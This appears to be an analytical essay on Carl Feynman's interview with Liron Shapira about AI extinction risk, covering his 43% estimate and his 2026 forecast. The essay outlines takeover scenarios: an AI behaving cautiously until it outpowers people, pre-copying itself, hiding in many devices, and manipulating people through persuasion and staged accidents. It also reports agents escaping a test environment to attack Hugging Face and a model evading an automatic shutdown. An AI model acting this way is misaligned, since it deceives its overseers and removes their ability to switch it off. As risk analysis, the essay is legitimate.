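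The AI could move to other computers, but not effortlessly. Feynman and Shapira guessed that a very efficient superintelligence might fit into one terabyte. Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so a careful AI would store copies elsewhere in advance. It would also need enough powerful chips to run on. Shapira suggested that it could hide in billions of badly protected devices, but Feynman wasn't sure it could think fast enough spread out like that. So the people who controlled the large data centres could still do a great deal if they acted together.

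Feynman expects an AI to understand this and behave well as long as people have more power than it does. It would stop being cautious only once it had spread out and had robots, factories and willing employees of its own. People would therefore see no reason to use the off switch until it no longer worked.

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI discovered the attack and shut the agents down. Unlike Feynman's cautious AI, these agents gave a warning by breaking the rules while people could still stop them. Feynman could reply that they weren't clever enough to wait, and that an AI that did wait would cause no incident for anyone to investigate.

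The incidents also tested his claim that companies couldn't stop. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, and admitted that its new security measures had caused great cost and delay. On 20 September another model gained unauthorised internet access. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after monitoring flagged the problem, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

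OpenAI, a leading company, did stop twice, and its board did not replace Sam Altman, the chief executive. That counts against the strongest version of Feynman's claim. But the second pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI always meant to resume. Directors who accept a temporary pause may still replace a chief executive who proposes to stop for good.

Other companies also kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic are slowing some releases, but neither has stopped. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that slowing development will take both joint action by the leading companies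 and government intervention.

OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes one company's off switch much better, but somebody still has to decide to use it, and Feynman's main doubt was about that decision.

### Persuasion instead of open attack

Feynman told Shapira that a treacherous turn would be more subtle than a helpful AI suddenly becoming a "slavering monster", and would work through "persuasion and apparent accidents". This fits the caution he expects of a superintelligence. An open attack would give governments a clear reason to cut the power, but they might argue for months about the cause of an accident, and people the AI had persuaded would not resist at all.

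Feynman had read a book in which AIs convince humanity that it is a cancer on the planet and should die out over two or three years, leaving the world to nature. He found this "chillingly plausible", and more likely than a future in which the internet and electricity fail one day. In another scenario, AIs entertain people so well that they lose interest in one another and stop having children. The diplomats and comedy writers in his thought experiment would make a superintelligence very persuasive. Shapira added that strange movements like QAnon already spread without a superintelligence's help.

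Experiments have found much smaller effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to change people's minds in conversation, and the researchers then compared those people's opinions with the opinions of people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

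A change of that size could decide an election if it lasted and worked outside an experiment, but it is far from persuading people to give up their lives or their hopes of having children. Extinction would also require almost complete success. If an AI persuaded 99.9% of humanity, about 8 million people would remain, and some would have children. Rival AIs might also argue the other side. The experiments don't show what a superintelligence could do, but Feynman offered no evidence that persuasion could work on nearly everyone.

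An AI could benefit from persuasion long before it reached that level. To stay switched on, it might only have to convince a few thousand directors, officials and engineers that they didn't need to switch it off yet.

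## His 43% estimate, his dates and how they have fared

Feynman thinks the safeguards may well fail, but he doesn't think failure is certain. He puts the chance of extinction at 43%, which means he considers survival slightly more likely.

The episode's title and introduction suggest an estimate higher than 43%. The title attributes to Feynman the claim that AGI likely means human extinction. In the introduction, recorded after the main conversation, Shapira asked Feynman whether his mainline scenario was the end of humanity in the next decade or so. Feynman replied, "It sure looks like that."

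Neither statement strictly contradicts 43%. A mainline scenario is the one a forecaster finds most likely, and its probability can be below half if there are many alternatives. The title is about what happens if somebody builds AGI. If Feynman saw more than a 14% chance that nobody would build it in time to matter, doom would be more likely than not if somebody did. But he gave no such figure, so 43% is the better guide to what he believes.

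### What he counts as doom

Feynman counts it as doom if humanity disappears within the next generation. He put the case where AIs persuade people not to have children, and those people then die of old age, "right on the boundary". Since he finds such persuasion plausible, his 43% estimate partly depends on whether that case counts as doom. He added that some slightly better futures might also count, but didn't describe them.

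Shapira tested this definition with an argument from the economist Robin Hanson that nobody can keep humanity as it is now, and that people's moral views have changed a great deal even within living memory. If AIs replace us and spread through the universe, the argument goes, perhaps we should think of them as our descendants and call the result progress.

Feynman said at first that this might be fine, depending on the details. When pressed, he said he loved his wife and children and didn't want them to die. He didn't object to a galaxy full of machine civilisations in 10,000 years. He would also accept a future in which people thrived for several generations, then merged with computers and settled space as "weird cyborgs".

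So Feynman objects much more to people being killed soon than to machines eventually inheriting the universe. Hanson's comparison with changing morals supports slow replacement, which Feynman already accepts, but it gives living people no reason to accept their own deaths. Hanson may not disagree, because when Shapira raised this in an earlier debate, Hanson answered that he didn't expect people to die soon. If so, he and Feynman differ mainly in their forecasts.

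Feynman also doubted that the successors would be worth much. He feared beings with "the powers of gods and the morals of bacteria", and Shapira agreed that competition would favour AIs that cared about little except reproducing. Shapira would take some comfort in a rich alien culture, even one that had killed everybody, but Feynman would still call that outcome doom.

### The other 57%

Feynman couldn't say exactly what happens in the other 57%. He mostly expects that "somebody smarter than me will do the right thing". He mentioned a few possibilities without dividing the 57% among them. People might keep AI aligned all the way up to superintelligence, which would then solve humanity's problems for good. A single benevolent AI might protect everyone, or AIs might adopt a morality that keeps people more or less in charge.

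Feynman also thought that people who tried to build heaven and fell short would probably still get something very nice. That is less obviously true of superintelligence than of a garden or a city. The possible failures he spent years listing with Yudkowsky suggest that a small mistake could ruin everything.

In most of the good outcomes Shapira imagines, people become frightened enough to stop in time. Once somebody has built a superintelligence, he puts the chance of a good outcome at 25% or less. Feynman seems more willing to believe that people could build one and survive, though he said he had no tree of possible futures as elaborate as Shapira's.

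It is reasonable to leave room for solutions one can't imagine, because engineers regularly solve problems that defeated other engineers. But this argument doesn't determine how much room to leave, and it would support 20% as easily as 57%.

### A guess adjusted by the news

Feynman explained how he arrived at his estimate in a comment under the LessWrong transcript. He began with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels". Every few weeks something in the news made him more or less worried, and he moved the figure by a few points. It was in the 70s for a while, had fallen to 43% by the interview, and was 41% when he wrote the comment.

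He considers the adjustments easier to defend than the starting point, but the starting point still largely determines the result. Moving from 50% to 41% multiplies the odds of doom by about 0.7. Someone who started at 10% and reacted to the same news in the same way would now be at about 7%.

One reader thought 43% was a good sign, recalling research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that people who give precise probabilities tend to forecast better. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), Tetlock writes that forecasters who use single percentage points are on average more accurate than those who use multiples of five, who are more accurate than those who use multiples of ten. Feynman replied that in his case "precision does not reflect accuracy".

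He was right to turn the compliment down. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy 888,328 forecasts about world politics lost when they were rounded. The best forecasters lost the most. But people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. Even in their tournament, rounding forecasts between 43% and 56% to the middle of that range worsened the error score by only 1.3% on average, so Feynman would have lost almost no accuracy by saying "about even".

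That exchange is also the only known independent response to the interview. Other sites list the episode, but nobody seems to have published a reply to his account of the factories or the off switch. The lack of replies is weak evidence about whether he is right, since few people outside Shapira's audience are likely to have heard him.

Shortly before the interview, Feynman had lowered his estimate by three points because more people were noticing the problem. His example was US Vice President JD Vance, who had apparently read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) confirms that Vance read it. Feynman admitted that powerful readers like Vance had not announced any conclusions, but thought that more knowledge had to be better. It might not be, because a politician who learns that superintelligence would bring enormous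 power may decide to build it first.

After the interview, he lowered the figure again because prominent people had signed a statement against building superintelligence. He almost certainly meant the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 and which gathered almost 65,000 signatures. The date fits because his comment also mentions the Claude test result that had raised his estimate, and that result came only a few weeks before the statement.

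The statement is milder than Feynman's description of it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was simply a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Still, people who agree on little else signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

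Feynman called the movement "very preliminary" and compared it to nuclear disarmament in the 1950s. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because campaigners helped bring about a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until the 1980s.

Another weakness of his method is that he raises his estimate whenever an event from an old doom scenario happens, but doesn't mention lowering it when a prediction fails. Unless he does both, his estimate will tend to rise, because some predictions on any long list will come true.

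### How his figure compares

Estimates by other people who follow AI closely cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The figures below come from Axios, including its article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and from a 2026 podcast in which Shapira described his own view and recalled those of his guests.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe |
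| Liron Shapira | 50% | Permanent loss of over 99% of the future's value by 2050 |
| Carl Feynman | 43%, later 41% | Humanity gone within the next generation |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | Doom, not further defined |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
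| Dean Ball, AI policy writer | 0.01% | Doom, not further defined |

Shapira's 50% and Feynman's 43% aren't directly comparable, because Shapira defines doom more broadly. If AIs kept a few million people alive in comfort and used the rest of the universe for something worthless, Shapira would call it doom and Feynman probably wouldn't. So two people with the same expectations could give these two figures. Shapira also says he would happily move his estimate by tens of percentage points, and that he chose 50% partly to show how strongly he disagrees with people who say 0.01%.

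Feynman is clearly more worried than Hinton, whose estimate is also for extinction. The gap with Hubinger may be smaller than it looks. If the danger is spread evenly over a thirty-year generation, 43% works out at about 17% per decade. But Feynman expects disaster fairly soon, so he doesn't think the danger is spread evenly.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Feynman says much the same about his own starting point. The table is therefore better evidence that informed people take extinction seriously than that the risk is 10% or 43%.

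### When he expects it

Feynman's dates are hard to reconcile. He agreed that humanity might well be gone "in the next decade or so", or around 2035. But he also expected the takeover to last about ten years, probably starting from the arrival of superintelligence. Both can be true only if superintelligence arrived almost immediately. As of December 2026 it has not arrived, so a ten-year takeover would end in late 2036 at the earliest. His "or so" allows for a delay of a year or two but not ten years.

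Shapira also asked about the point of no return. Feynman agreed that people could still stop if everybody suddenly understood the danger, but then said the point might already have passed, because people can recognise it only afterwards. These answers are compatible, since people may be able to stop and yet be certain not to.

He was more definite about when it would probably be too late. Once several superintelligences are running several autonomous factory systems, he said, it would be hard to see how anyone could fix things, though he still left a "substantial probability" that somebody would find a solution he didn't understand. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence or an autonomous factory system, so by this test there is still time.

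His private plans reflect the same uncertainty. He invests for retirement and looks forward to getting another dog. He also pays the cryonics company Alcor to freeze his brain if he dies. When he signed up, about ten years before the interview, he imagined waking in the 22nd century. He now thinks he needs the arrangement for only "another few years".

### The forecast for 2026

Feynman had published a much more exact forecast six months before the interview. In December 2024 a LessWrong user asked for the best arguments that AGI was very close. Feynman answered with a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive between January and August 2026, with "paradise or mass death" soon afterwards. His was the shortest timeline anyone in the discussion had proposed.

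He reasoned that human researchers alone double the abilities of AI every two years. Once AI does half the work, the next doubling takes one year. The improved AI then helps to produce another doubling in six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take a finite time:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Feynman thought the one-year doubling was already under way, because programmers had for at least six months been using AI assistants that roughly doubled their output. If that doubling was nearly complete, the rest of the series would take another 12 months and end around January 2026. If it was only half complete, its remaining six months would push the end to June 2026, 18 months away. Feynman wrote August, so he seems to have made a small mistake or allowed some slack.

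In this model the tenth doubling takes 17 hours, hardly enough time to train and test a better AI. Feynman expected the process to end when the software reached the limits of the available hardware, but he didn't say how many doublings that would allow.

The claim that assistants doubled programmers' output was also weakly supported. Another user had seen estimates of a 10% gain at best. Feynman replied that he had timed himself writing three computer-vision programs, first by hand and then with an assistant. Three programs is a very small sample, and he had already solved each problem by the time he used the assistant. If assistants raised AI researchers' output by only 10%, a two-year doubling time would shrink to about 22 months instead of 12.

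Feynman pointed out three weaknesses in his own forecast. Governments might ban the use of AI to develop AI, or companies might choose to hold back. He called his model "extremely naive" for assuming that an AI twice as capable would work twice as fast on the next version. Superintelligence might also need far better chips. Manufacturers need more than a year to go from a finished design to mass production, so the designs for mid-2026 chips were almost finished when he wrote. But he thought hardware was probably not the obstacle, because he estimated that the human brain needs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

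The window ended without superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. In September Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, was still writing about what would happen "if we build superintelligence", Axios reported. OpenAI's first pause came too late in the summer to explain why superintelligence hadn't arrived by then.

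Feynman had given this outcome an 80% chance, so it hardly discredits him. Someone who had put the chance of superintelligence at 1% would have given the outcome a 99% chance, about 1.2 times Feynman's figure, and so did only slightly better. The outcome does count heavily against anyone who firmly predicted the scenario, which Feynman was careful not to do.

Soon after his window closed, AI did solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, according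 to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

Feynman's loop, however, depends on AI being good at AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

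A computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI quickly learns whether an idea works. Research on training involves slow, expensive experiments and judgement about which to run. One failed task isn't conclusive, and AI can speed up research a great deal by writing the code while people supply the ideas. But the weakest part of Feynman's forecast was probably his assumption that each doubling would take half as long as the last.

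Small changes to that assumption move the date by years. If the one-year doubling began in mid-2024, as he thought, and each doubling took 80% as long as the previous one, the series would end in mid-2029. At 90% it would end in mid-2034, and if the doublings didn't get shorter it would never end.
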